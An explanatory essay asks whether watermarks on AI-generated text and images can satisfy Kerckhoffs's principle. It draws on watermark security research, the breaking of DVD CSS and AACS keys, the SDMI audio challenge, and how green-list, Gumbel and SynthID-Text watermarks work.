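# Can watermarks on AI output satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle?

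## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a watermark

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short secret value that its users can change. Most civilian encryption follows this rule, with public methods and private keys. Companies that generate text and images with AI now hide signals called watermarks in their output so that a detector can later recognise it. Unlike a cipher, which serves people who share a secret, a watermark on AI output is most useful when strangers can check it, so it is not obvious that watermarks can meet the same standard.

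### The principle in 1883 and 1949

In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French army journal. The paper listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use for an unlimited time. The first is that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The other three concern the telegraph, portability and ease of use.

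By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, such as tables, code books and mechanical devices, rather than the key. He argued that even if every clerk is loyal, when too many people hold a secret code book, the enemy may capture it in any engagement in which one of them takes part. The army therefore has to restrict it to its commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could pass on to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy.

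A design is also hard to replace. An army that loses a code book must write a new one and get it to every holder, while correspondents who lose a key only have to agree on another. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English reprint, points out that the second requirement is well known but readers often forget the clause about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the middle of a long campaign. Until the correspondents change the key, an enemy who has found it can read each new message at once.

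Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), built the same assumption into the mathematics of ciphers. He treated a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, and assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key. He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to eventually discover the system. Under this assumption, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader.

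Shannon also counted the enemy's uncertainty about which method was used as part of the key. A secret method is, in effect, a very short key that is hard to change. For example, if an analyst cannot tell which of three equally likely cipher types produced a message, that uncertainty is equivalent to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of key.

Shannon did not analyze what he called concealment systems, such as invisible ink or a message hidden in an innocent text, because he considered them primarily a psychological problem. Watermarks developed from these systems, so researchers had to work out separately what Kerckhoffs's principle means for them.

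### How a detector works

The doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), written at Meta and the French research institute Inria, defines watermarking as hiding information about an object within the object itself. Italian papermakers did this in the 13th century with wire shapes that left thin places in the sheet. For digital content, an embedder makes small changes to pixels, sound samples or word choices, and a detector looks for traces of those changes. A watermark may carry a message, such as the identity of an owner, or signal only that it is present.

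Detection is a statistical test. The detector computes a score from the content, using a key in most designs, and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked content whose score passes the threshold.

The detector's threshold sets the false positive rate. Suppose the embedder hides a fixed string of 20 bits, and the detector reads 20 bits back and compares them. On an unmarked image each bit matches by chance half the time, so all 20 match with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Editing a marked image may corrupt a bit, so the provider may decide to accept 19 matches as well. The false positive rate then rises to 21 in 2²⁰, or about one in 50,000. A longer string can allow the same tolerance for damage without raising the rate.

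Large platforms need very low false-positive rates. Fernandez gives the example of Facebook, where users upload billions of images a day and a rate of one in a thousand would produce millions of false detections. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, a comparison of older and newer image watermarks, set the rate at one in a million, which would still produce about a thousand false detections per billion unmarked images. They argue that a modest guarantee that holds against all attacks is worth far more than an astronomically small rate that holds only under a few kinds of image processing.

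The false positive rate describes ordinary unmarked content. It gives no protection against somebody who builds an image in order to trigger the detector.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker may want to remove a watermark or forge one. Removal means altering marked content so that the detector no longer flags it. Forgery, also called spoofing, means getting the detector to flag content that the provider's system did not produce.

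Removing a watermark harms the people who rely on it, such as a voter looking at a fabricated photograph or a platform that must mark synthetic images. If someone forges a watermark onto genuine work, the person who made that work is harmed. For example, viewers may dismiss a photographer's real picture of a massacre as AI-generated. Forgery also harms the provider, which takes the blame for material its system never made.

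Removal makes a negative result less reliable, but a negative result was always weak evidence because many models add no watermark at all. Forgery does more damage because it undermines a positive result, the only result that can support a firm conclusion. Fernandez notes that most attacks aim at removal but suggests that forgery may be the more significant problem. Fernandez also says that forging is currently considerably difficult for anyone without full access to the embedder or the extractor (the part of the detector that reads the mark). Publishing a detector in full gives everyone full access to the extractor.

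Fernandez argues that most criminal organisations and belligerent states can now train their own generative models and will leave the watermark out. The purpose of watermarking is then to dissuade the other 99% of the population by making removal complicated and deliberate. This is a reasonable defence of a watermark that can be removed, but it does not extend to forgery. A private model with no watermark does not help someone who wants a real photograph to test positive for another company's mark.

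### Robustness and security

Watermark researchers distinguish robustness, which is a mark's ability to survive edits such as image compression, from security, which concerns whether an opponent can access and control the mark. In *Considerations on watermarking security* (2001), Kalker questioned the habit of deriving security requirements from copyright and copy protection alone, and offered definitions that the field still quotes. Kalker defined a robust watermark as a communication channel inside the content whose capacity shrinks smoothly as the content degrades, and security as the inability of unauthorised users to access that channel.

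In *Watermarking security part I*, Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005) explained that access to the channel means removing, reading or writing the hidden message. They also warned that intention alone does not separate security from robustness, because compressing an image has the same effect on the mark whether the person wants to destroy the mark or save disk space. They therefore assigned ordinary processing such as compression to robustness, whatever the motive, and kept "security" for deliberate attacks that go further, in particular by learning something about the key.

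Cayre and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs's assumption that the opponent knows the embedding and detection algorithms and lacks only the key. In support, they add that nobody can measure how much protection a secret algorithm provides, so nobody can rely on it. A company may still keep its algorithm private, but it cannot count that privacy as security.

What remains is to measure how well the key stays hidden. Every marked image that an opponent collects may leak a little information about it. If K is the key and O the set of observations, the opponent's remaining uncertainty is

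H(K | O) = H(K) − I(K; O),

that is, the uncertainty at the start minus the information about the key in the observations. When the remainder reaches zero, only one key fits. The security level is the number of observations that an opponent needs to reach that point. Many watermark keys consist of continuous values, for which this formula no longer measures uncertainty properly, and there the authors ask instead how many observations allow an accurate estimate. In the simplest case the smallest achievable error falls in inverse proportion to the number of independent observations. For an AI provider that releases marked images by the million under one key, even a small leak per image adds up.

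The answer depends on what else the opponent can see. Cayre and colleagues consider an opponent with marked content alone, one who also knows the hidden messages, and one who also has the unmarked originals. The last case matters because a key learned from old films that once circulated unmarked will also work on new films, for which the opponent has no clean copy. In their journal article *Watermarking security* (2005), Cayre and colleagues calculated security levels in all three cases for two common methods, including spread spectrum.

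Spread-spectrum watermarks hide their message in faint pseudo-random patterns, called carriers, which depend on the key. Such a scheme does not automatically satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, even though its method can be public and its carriers look like noise. Cayre and Bas (2008) reported in *Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* that, under realistic assumptions about the hidden messages, an opponent who has only marked content can estimate the secret carriers accurately, using techniques for separating mixed signals. Because having a key does not show how secure a scheme is, they sorted schemes into four security classes.

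A watermark key also differs from a cipher key in that an opponent can use any key that does the same job as the original. In *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (2012), Bas and Furon therefore defined an effective key length based on the probability of guessing any equivalent key. A key with many bits may have a short effective length. In the two schemes they examined, improving security did not necessarily reduce robustness, so a design with both may be possible.

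### What "public" can mean

In Kerckhoffs's army, the sender and receiver were on the same side and didn't have to decipher messages for the enemy. Watermark detection often has to serve the general public, including attackers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum says a watermark has to be "accessible", so that people can test content for it, and "reliable", so that malicious actors cannot trivially remove it, even though they too may have permission to test. He calls this a significant technical challenge.

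A company that describes its watermark as public may have disclosed very different amounts.

| Level of disclosure | What the attacker has | What the provider can still keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marked content | The method, the key and the detector |
| Method known | Marked content and a description of the method | The key and the working detector |
| Query access | The detector's answers to content that the attacker submits | The key and the detector's code |
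| Published detector | The detector's code and whatever key or network weights it uses | A separate embedding key, if the watermark has one |

Kerckhoffs's second requirement is about the second row. Query access gives an attacker more than that requirement assumes, and the harm it does depends heavily on the number of queries. Cayre and colleagues report that an attacker needs around N queries to estimate the secret of a basic spread-spectrum watermark with N components from the detector's answers. For the asymmetric schemes known in 2005, in which the detector uses a different key from the embedder, the number was around N². With 1,000 components, that is about a thousand queries for the basic watermark and a million for the asymmetric schemes. A provider that limits queries per user might therefore stop the attack on the asymmetric schemes but not the one on the basic watermark.

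Kerckhoffs's principle requires a watermark to withstand publication of its detector only if the detector doesn't contain the secret key. In a secret-key watermark, the embedder and the detector use the same key, so anyone who can detect the mark can also produce it. Publishing the full detector would reveal that key, which the principle allows to stay secret. In a publicly detectable watermark, anyone can check the mark with a public key, but only the holder of a private key can produce it. The detector contains no secret, so the scheme should remain secure when the whole detector is published.

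Researchers do not always separate these cases. Fernandez distinguishes attackers with full access to the algorithm and its parameters (white-box), access only to inputs and outputs (black-box), and no knowledge of the system (no-box). Gesny and Giboulot use a similar scale, with an extra level for attackers who have no detector but can consult a substitute. They describe the white-box case as the closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. Yet in that case they also give the attacker the key to Broken-Arrows, an older image watermark, although the principle allows the key to stay secret. They admit that this is unfair to Broken-Arrows.

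Many recent image watermarks use a neural network as the detector, and it is hard to say which part of it is the key. Fernandez suggests treating the extractor's weights as the secret key. Gesny and Giboulot write that such detectors have no concept of a key and that publishing one compromises it completely. Under both descriptions, nothing remains secret once the detector is public.

### Measuring what disclosure adds

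Some watermarks are easy to remove without inside knowledge, and publication is not to blame for that. The test must therefore measure how much each level of disclosure adds to what an attacker could already do without it, separately for removal and for forgery.

A report that gives only the removal rate after a watermark's detector is published hides whether publication caused the weakness. Suppose ordinary editing removes one watermark from 90% of images, and access to the published detector raises that to 95%. For a second watermark, the rate rises from 5% to 95%. Publication made the second watermark easy to remove, so it fails Kerckhoffs's principle with respect to removal. Publication made little difference to the first, which was already weak and fails Kerckhoffs's other requirement, that the system be unbreakable in practice.

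A fair comparison must measure both success rates at the same loss of quality and with the same stated number of queries or amount of computing. Attacks on watermarks tend to degrade the content, as Fernandez stresses, and an attacker who is free to ruin the picture can remove any watermark.

An attacker who knows nothing about the watermark usually starts with a much lower chance of success at forgery. If they submit unmarked images at random, they succeed at about the false positive rate. The known exception is the copy attack, in which the attacker copies a mark from one piece of content into another. Cayre and colleagues considered this problem solved for authentication, because designers knew by 2005 that an authentication mark must depend on the content it is in, as a digital signature does. A watermark that doesn't depend on its content may be open to forgery even before anyone publishes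 anything about it.

A leaked key is also harder to recover from with a watermark than with a cipher. Correspondents who change their cipher key protect their next message. A provider can mark new output with a new key, but everything it has already released still carries the old one. The detector must either keep accepting the old key, which forgers can use, or stop recognizing the older output.

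Fernandez judged in January 2025 that watermarking does not follow Kerckhoffs's principle by default, because letting third parties detect a watermark discloses something, such as the extractor, that they can use to remove or forge the mark. Fernandez knew of no case at the time in which anyone but a model's owner had run the detection, and objected that this made the provider both judge and jury. In the thesis, Fernandez points to two possible remedies from cryptography: watermarks with separate public and private keys, and protocols that prove a mark is present without revealing what would help to remove it. Neither had spread widely, mainly because of the computation they required.

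That judgement is more about sharing detectors than publishing methods. Google's text watermark SynthID-Text, for example, has a public method and a secret key, and a scheme of that type may satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle as long as only the provider runs the detector. Letting outsiders run the detector themselves is a problem because it contains the key. The film industry had the same problem in the 1990s with DVD players, each of which contained a decryption key.

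## DVD encryption and its successor: a secret scheme, then a public one

The film industry kept the design of its DVD encryption, the Content Scramble System (CSS), secret, and outsiders broke it in 1999. Its successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), has a published specification and uses a strong public cipher, but attackers still extracted keys from its players in 2007. In both systems, the keys were stored in players that customers owned and could take apart. A company that publishes the detector for a secret-key watermark distributes its key in much the same way.

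### CSS and its failure in 1999

Film studios began to consider digital releases in the early 1990s, but they feared that buyers would make perfect copies and send them around the internet. Members of the consumer electronics and computer industries developed the encryption scheme CSS for them in mid-1996, and the studios began selling DVDs in 1997. According to Judge Newman's US appeals court opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), manufacturers licensed CSS by paying an administrative fee for a set of player keys and the other information they needed, and they had to keep the player keys confidential.

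A DVD stored 409 encrypted copies of its disc key, and each copy needed a different player key to unlock it. Every player held a few player keys. It used one of them to unlock the disc key, used the disc key to unlock a title key, and used the title key to decrypt the film.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player and recovered its player keys and everything else needed to decrypt a disc. Hoy (2000), the president of the association that licensed CSS, told a court that the original break came through the licence of one software company, Xing. According to Newman, the evidence suggests that Johansen wanted to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Johansen's program, DeCSS, copied a film to a hard drive with almost no loss of quality.

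By the end of 1999, hundreds of websites were carrying DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, with partial success. In January 2000 they sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine whose website had posted the program, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against trafficking in tools that circumvent copy protection. The trial court barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, but acknowledged that the program was still widely available. The appeals court upheld the order.

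Johansen had taken the keys from a player. On 8 November 1999, Stevenson (1999) showed in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that an attacker did not need a player. Stevenson had no official documentation and worked from anonymously posted source code. With that code and the data on a disc, an ordinary 450 MHz computer could recover the disc key in less than 18 seconds.

### Three separate faults

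CSS had a secret design, a weak cipher, and keys that its users possessed. Each of these faults caused separate damage, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) called CSS another example of an industry meeting in secret and designing something "embarrassingly weak". The secrecy did not cause the weakness, but it kept independent cryptographers from checking the cipher before the studios committed to it. By the time Stevenson published, DVDs had been on sale for about two years and the studios could not change the format of the players in people's homes.

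The cipher used 40-bit keys because US export rules at the time limited key length. An attacker could try all 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Stevenson's method needed only about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, so breaking the cipher took roughly 33,000 times less work than trying every key. Stevenson concluded that films would have been exposed even if every manufacturer had stored its keys securely in hardware.

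This weakness also made revoking a leaked player key less effective. Each disc stored a separate copy of its key for each player key, so the studios could in principle have left the copy for a leaked player key off new discs. But Stevenson showed that anyone with one working player key could derive others.

Schneier argued that the DVD scheme would have been flawed even with triple-DES, a far stronger cipher in common use at the time. A software player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the computer must contain the key, the method and eventually the decrypted film. Manufacturers were supposed to disguise the decryption program, but Schneier thought that this would delay attackers by only a couple of weeks. One skilled person could then write software for everyone else to use. Schneier accepted that the scheme would work inside tamperproof hardware, but considered such hardware largely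 a myth.

The secret design violated Kerckhoffs's principle, and the weak cipher violated his requirement that a system be unbreakable in practice. Distributing the keys to customers was a different kind of mistake. Under the principle, a designer can assume that the opponent lacks the key, but anyone who bought a DVD player got a key inside it. Kerckhoffs made a similar complaint about secret code books, which an army can't protect once too many people have them.

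### Broadcast encryption

If some keys are bound to leak, the publisher needs a way to stop them from working on new discs while all other players can still play those discs. This is a case of broadcast encryption, in which a sender transmits one message to a large audience but only a chosen subset can decrypt it. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor named the problem and first treated it formally in 1993.

Disc players make the problem harder because they are usually offline. They cannot receive new keys each time the publisher revokes a player, so each must rely on the keys installed at the factory and the data on the disc. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presented two efficient schemes for such devices. In both, the publisher encrypts the film once with a new content key. The publisher then encrypts that short key several times, using long-lived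 keys shared by different groups of devices, and puts the encrypted copies of the key on the disc.

In the simpler solution, the complete-subtree method, the devices are the leaves of a binary tree. Every node in the tree has its own random key, and each device stores the keys on the path from its leaf up to the root. With 8 devices there are 15 keys, and each device holds 4: its own, one shared with its neighbour, one shared by the 4 devices in its half of the tree, and one shared by all 8.

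As long as nobody has leaked a key, the publisher encrypts the content key once, under the key that all 8 share. Suppose that device 3 is then compromised. The publisher can no longer use any of the 4 keys that device 3 holds, but three subtrees remain that do not contain it:

- device 4 alone;
- devices 1 and 2;
- devices 5 to 8.

The publisher encrypts 3 copies of the content key, one under each subtree's key. Device 3 can't unlock any of them, and each of the other 7 devices can unlock exactly one. If the publisher shuts out several devices, their owners gain nothing by pooling their keys, because none of them has a key that unlocks any copy.

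In general, shutting out r devices among N takes at most

r · log₂(N / r)

copies. For one device in 8 this gives log₂ 8 = 3. For two it gives 2 · log₂ 4 = 4, which is the number needed if one compromised device is in each half of the tree.

The other solution, called subset difference, uses fewer copies but requires each device to store more keys. A group can be any subtree minus a smaller subtree inside it, so "everyone except device 3" is a single group with a single key. Each device computes most of its keys from a smaller stored set. The following table applies the formulas of Naor and colleagues to a system with 2²⁰ devices, or about a million. The first row covers the case where each device has only its own key.

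| Method | Keys stored in each device | Copies needed to shut out 1 device | Copies needed to shut out 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each device | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,047,576 |
| Complete subtree | 21 | 20 | at most about 10,000 |
| Subset difference | 211 | 1 | at most 1,999 |

A publisher can block a leaked key only after finding out whose it is. Naor and colleagues therefore added a tracing procedure that works with either method and identifies the source of the keys in an illegal player.

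### AACS and the keys extracted in 2007

AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, adopted the subset difference method. Eight companies, including Intel, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros., developed it. *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, lists encryption with a published algorithm and the ability to revoke individual compromised devices among its design goals. AACS uses AES, a public standard, with 128-bit keys. The document's version history begins in April 2005, and a 2006 version from AACS LA was public in March 2007, while people were attacking the players. Manufacturers still needed a licence to build a player and had to keep its device keys secret.

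Each disc contains a Media Key Block, which holds the encrypted copies of the content key, here called the Media Key. A player uses its device keys to compute a processing key, which decrypts the Media Key. The player then uses the Media Key to unlock the title keys that decrypt the film. A 31-bit number gives each player's position in the tree, so the tree has room for about two billion players. When a set of device keys leaks, AACS LA issues a new block from which those keys no longer yield the correct Media Key. AACS LA estimates that each revocation adds 1.28 encrypted copies on average.

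AACS therefore corrected two of CSS's faults and prepared for the third. In late 2006 and early 2007, attackers extracted keys from player software and did not have to break AES.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) followed these attacks in a series of posts. The earliest attacks recovered title keys, each of which decrypts only one film, so someone had to obtain every new disc and publish its key. In February 2007 a member of an online forum extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player application. Such a key would normally decrypt few discs, but because of a quirk in how processing keys had been chosen for the discs released so far, this one decrypted every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. In *More AACS Cracking*, Schneier (2007) remarked that both formats were designed with such cracks in mind and had mechanisms to recover security for future films. It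 was not yet clear how well those mechanisms would work.

If AACS LA had shut out the affected software players at once, law-abiding owners could no longer have used them to play discs, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out. In April, AACS LA instead announced that it was expiring the keys of certain players in cooperation with their makers, who gave customers new keys through an online update. One of these players was InterVideo's. Its owner, Corel, warned customers that they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs without the free update, according to RCPmag's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

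The first discs that the leaked keys could not decrypt were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key had appeared online. Much of the delay came from the licence, which gave manufacturers ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. Customers who received the discs early confirmed that the old keys did not work on them. However, Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had released an update that could copy the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and held it back until AACS LA had revoked the others.

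AACS LA could work out which player SlySoft had used and revoke that key too, but only after another ninety days. Princeton CITP estimated that even with a shorter notice period, pressing and shipping discs would take several weeks. An attacker with several unpublished keys could stay ahead of revocation by releasing them one at a time.

As its designers had promised, revocation made the leaked keys fail on new discs, but it could not protect discs already sold and was too slow to keep new releases protected for long. These events do not show how much publishing the specification helped the attackers, because AACS also differed from CSS in its cipher and key management. However, Johansen's group had extracted keys from a CSS player without a published specification, so keeping the AACS design secret would probably have delayed the attackers only briefly.

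### Audio watermarks with undisclosed designs

The music industry tried a secret design for watermarks at about the same time. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, wanted players to refuse certain compressed copies of songs. A watermark in the audio would mark the songs covered by this rule. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat four candidate watermarks and two other technologies within about three weeks.

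*Reading Between the Lines* (2001), by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports the results of a team from Princeton and Rice universities. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They had to alter the second song so that it sounded the same but the detector found no mark. They had no description of the method and no access to the embedding or detecting software. They could only submit a file to an online checker and learn whether it passed.

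The team defeated all four watermarks, according to the consortium's own checkers. The sound quality of the results was in some dispute. At least one of the altered songs passed the consortium's later test with expert listeners, and the team was confident that it could reduce the distortion further with more marked music. The researchers worked out enough of one watermark's method to find what appeared to be its description in a US patent. They wrote that security designers should never rely on the obscurity of an algorithm, and that this is "doubly true when the algorithm is patented".

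The entrants had copies of a song both with and without its mark, which is the most revealing of the three situations that Cayre and colleagues later analysed. Craver and colleagues observed that the entrants otherwise had less information than a real infringer, who could, for example, buy a player and study the detector inside it.

The result is evidence against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't show that these watermarks depended on secrecy. All four were weak enough to fail while their designs were undisclosed, so publishing the designs could hardly have made removal more successful. The challenge also didn't test forgery. In the planned system, the absence of a second, fragile mark would show that someone had compressed the song. An infringer could have tried to restore that mark after compression, but the checkers did not allow for this approach.

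The consortium then tried to keep the results secret as well. The researchers had given up their share of a small cash prize because accepting it required signing a confidentiality agreement. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported that in April 2001 the consortium's lawyer warned them that disclosing their findings could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Craver and colleagues published the paper at a security conference later that year.

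### How far the comparison holds for AI watermarks

A published secret-key detector, like a DVD player, must contain the key to work. Its key is, if anything, more exposed, because anyone who downloads a detector with readable code can read the key, while Johansen's group had to reverse-engineer a player. A provider could release only a disguised version of the software, but Schneier's objection to disguised players would apply to that too.

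A player key lets a pirate decrypt and copy films, whereas the key to a secret-key watermark lets a forger put the provider's mark on text that the provider's model never wrote. The forger can also use the key to check whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked.

AACS protects its Media Key Blocks against forgery. AACS LA signs each block with a private key that it never gives to manufacturers, and every player checks the signature with a public key. Players have to protect the public key against replacement, but they don't have to hide it, since nobody can use it to sign a false block. A publicly detectable watermark could also use a private key for signing and a public key for checking, with the signature hidden in the content.

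If the key to a secret-key watermark leaked, the provider's remaining hope would be revocation. Revocation works in AACS because players hold different keys, so AACS LA can exclude one player and leave the rest working. But everyone who downloads a published watermark detector gets the same key, so the provider cannot trace or exclude a single user and can only replace the key for everybody.

Replacing keys works reasonably well for discs because a revoked player key opens only the films that were on sale before the revocation. A forger with an old watermark key, however, can mark text written years later for as long as the detector accepts that key. The provider can stop this only by giving up detection of its older output, because it can't recall and re-mark copies that are already in other people's documents and on their websites. A provider bound by the EU's requirement that old marks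 stay detectable could not give up that detection.

On its own, the detector cannot restrict the old key to text from before the leak, because a text does not carry a reliable date. If the watermark encoded the date, a forger with the key could write any date. The provider would need independent evidence of when the text existed, such as a dated copy in an archive or a log of everything its model had produced. Such a log could establish where the text came from without any watermark.

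Separate keys could help if the provider gave detectors only to a limited group. Suppose it gave ten news organisations detectors with different keys, and marked every text under all ten. If one key leaked, the provider could retire it, and the other nine detectors would still work on old text. Each text would need room for ten marks, though, and short texts may not have enough. Separate keys also would not help with a public detector, because an attacker could then get all ten.

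The comparison also leaves out that an AI provider, unlike the studios, can keep the detector and its key on its own servers. It can let outsiders submit text and receive only an answer, so an attacker gets query access instead of the key. A film has to reach the viewer in decrypted form, which is why Schneier believed that no scheme could protect it on a home computer.

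## SynthID-Text and other text watermarks with a public method and a secret key

Google published its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic announced a version of it for its Claude models in August 2026, and OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain. All three companies have explained how their watermarks work and kept their keys secret. The arrangement resembles AACS, which also uses a public cipher, except that customers never receive a device containing the key. An attacker has a description of the method and as much marked text as the models will write. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the description should not help an attacker who lacks the key.

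### How a key can steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number then determines which one comes next. Raschka's illustrated explanation, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, uses a sentence that begins "The weather today is cold and". The model in the example gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%, and any of the four would fit the sentence.

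Normally nobody can reconstruct the random number used to choose each token. A watermark replaces it with a number computed from a secret key and the last few tokens, which looks random to anyone without the key. The detector has the key, so it can recompute the number at every position in a text and check whether the tokens agree with the numbers more often than they would by chance. It doesn't need the model or the user's prompt.

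The tokens that go into the computation are called the context. With a context of four tokens, the key and the words "today is cold and" determine the numbers for the next choice. If an editor changes one of those words, the detector computes unrelated numbers for that choice and finds no evidence of the mark there. Changing a single token therefore removes the evidence at its own position and the next four. The mark survives editing better with a shorter context, but short contexts recur often, so an observer sees many choices made with the same numbers.

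The *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), divides a text watermark of this kind into three parts: the generator that produces numbers from the key, the rule that uses those numbers to pick a token, and the score that the detector computes. Green lists, the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text can all use the same generator, but they differ in the rule and the score.

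### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the most widely studied method in 2023. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each token. The system makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, and the model then samples a token as usual.

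The system does this by adding a fixed amount δ to the raw score of each green token, which multiplies the token's weight by e^δ. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" is the only green word among the four. Its weight rises from 0.30 to 2.22, while the other three keep their combined weight of 0.70, so its probability becomes 2.22 / 2.92, or 76%. The addition has almost no effect when one token is nearly certain. A red word with a probability of 99.9%, for example, still has 99.3% afterwards.

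The detector counts the green tokens. If the list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and g of the T tokens in a text are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance predicts. For a text of 200 tokens and a list share of 0.25, chance predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the text contains 90, z = 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. If the tokens of an unmarked text fell on the list independently, fewer than one such text in a billion would contain 90 green tokens. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) set the threshold at 4, which a text of this length reaches with 75 green tokens.

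Green lists change the model's probabilities. Favoring the listed words more strongly makes the mark easier to detect but leads the model to choose words it would otherwise have used less often.

### The Gumbel method

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a method in 2022 that leaves the probabilities alone. The key and the context give each token v a number r(v) between 0 and 1. The system then picks the token with the largest value of

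r(v)^(1/p(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gave it. The following table applies the rule to the weather example, with made-up values of r.

| Word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

"Overcast" wins. "Cloudy" has the highest keyed number, but the rule raises that number to the 20th power because the word is so unlikely.

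Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with exactly the probability p that the model gave it. The chosen token, which has the largest r^(1/p), is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several independent events of this kind, the probability that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the total rate. Since the token probabilities add up to 1, this equals p.

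The detector recomputes r for each token that appears in the text and adds up

S = Σ −ln(1 − r).

For "overcast" the term is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. In unmarked text the terms average 1, so the total for 200 tokens is about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. If two tokens were equally likely at every step, the terms would average 1.5 and the total would be about 300, roughly seven standard deviations above the unmarked level.

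Once the key and the context are fixed, this rule is deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. Meta's watermark TextSeal restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the context determine several scoring functions that each give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The system draws candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them at random, and keeps the higher-scoring candidate in each pair, breaking ties at random. Each round, or layer, uses a different scoring function.

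With two layers there are four candidates. Suppose that the functions give these scores:

| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| gloomy | 1 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0 | 1 |

The system draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "gloomy". A likely word can appear more than once.

1. In the first layer, "grey" meets "overcast" and wins by 1 to 0.
2. The other "grey" meets "gloomy". Both have a 1, and a coin toss sends "gloomy" through.
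3. In the second layer, "grey" meets "gloomy" and loses by 0 to 1.

The model writes "gloomy", which has a 1 in both layers. "Cloudy" could not have won because the system never drew it.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of all its tokens in every layer and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. When two words are equally likely, the winner of the first layer has a score of 1 about 62.5% of the time. In the second layer, this falls to about 61% because the first layer has already narrowed the choice. Each further layer therefore adds less evidence. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers and a context of four tokens. A literal tournament of that depth would need more than a billion candidates per token, but they also describe a version that can be computed quickly.

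When each match has only two candidates, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average over the keys, because every word is equally likely to receive a 1. Larger matches produce a stronger mark but distort the text. Google uses matches of two in its Gemini models. In a live experiment covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Dathathri and colleagues found no loss of quality in users' ratings. They acknowledge that different answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike.

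### Text that carries little of the mark

All these methods work only when the model has more than one plausible next token, because the key works by influencing which one is chosen. Detection is also harder in short texts. In the green-list example, a 50-token text with the same 45% share of green tokens would have a z-score of only about 3.3, half that of the longer text.

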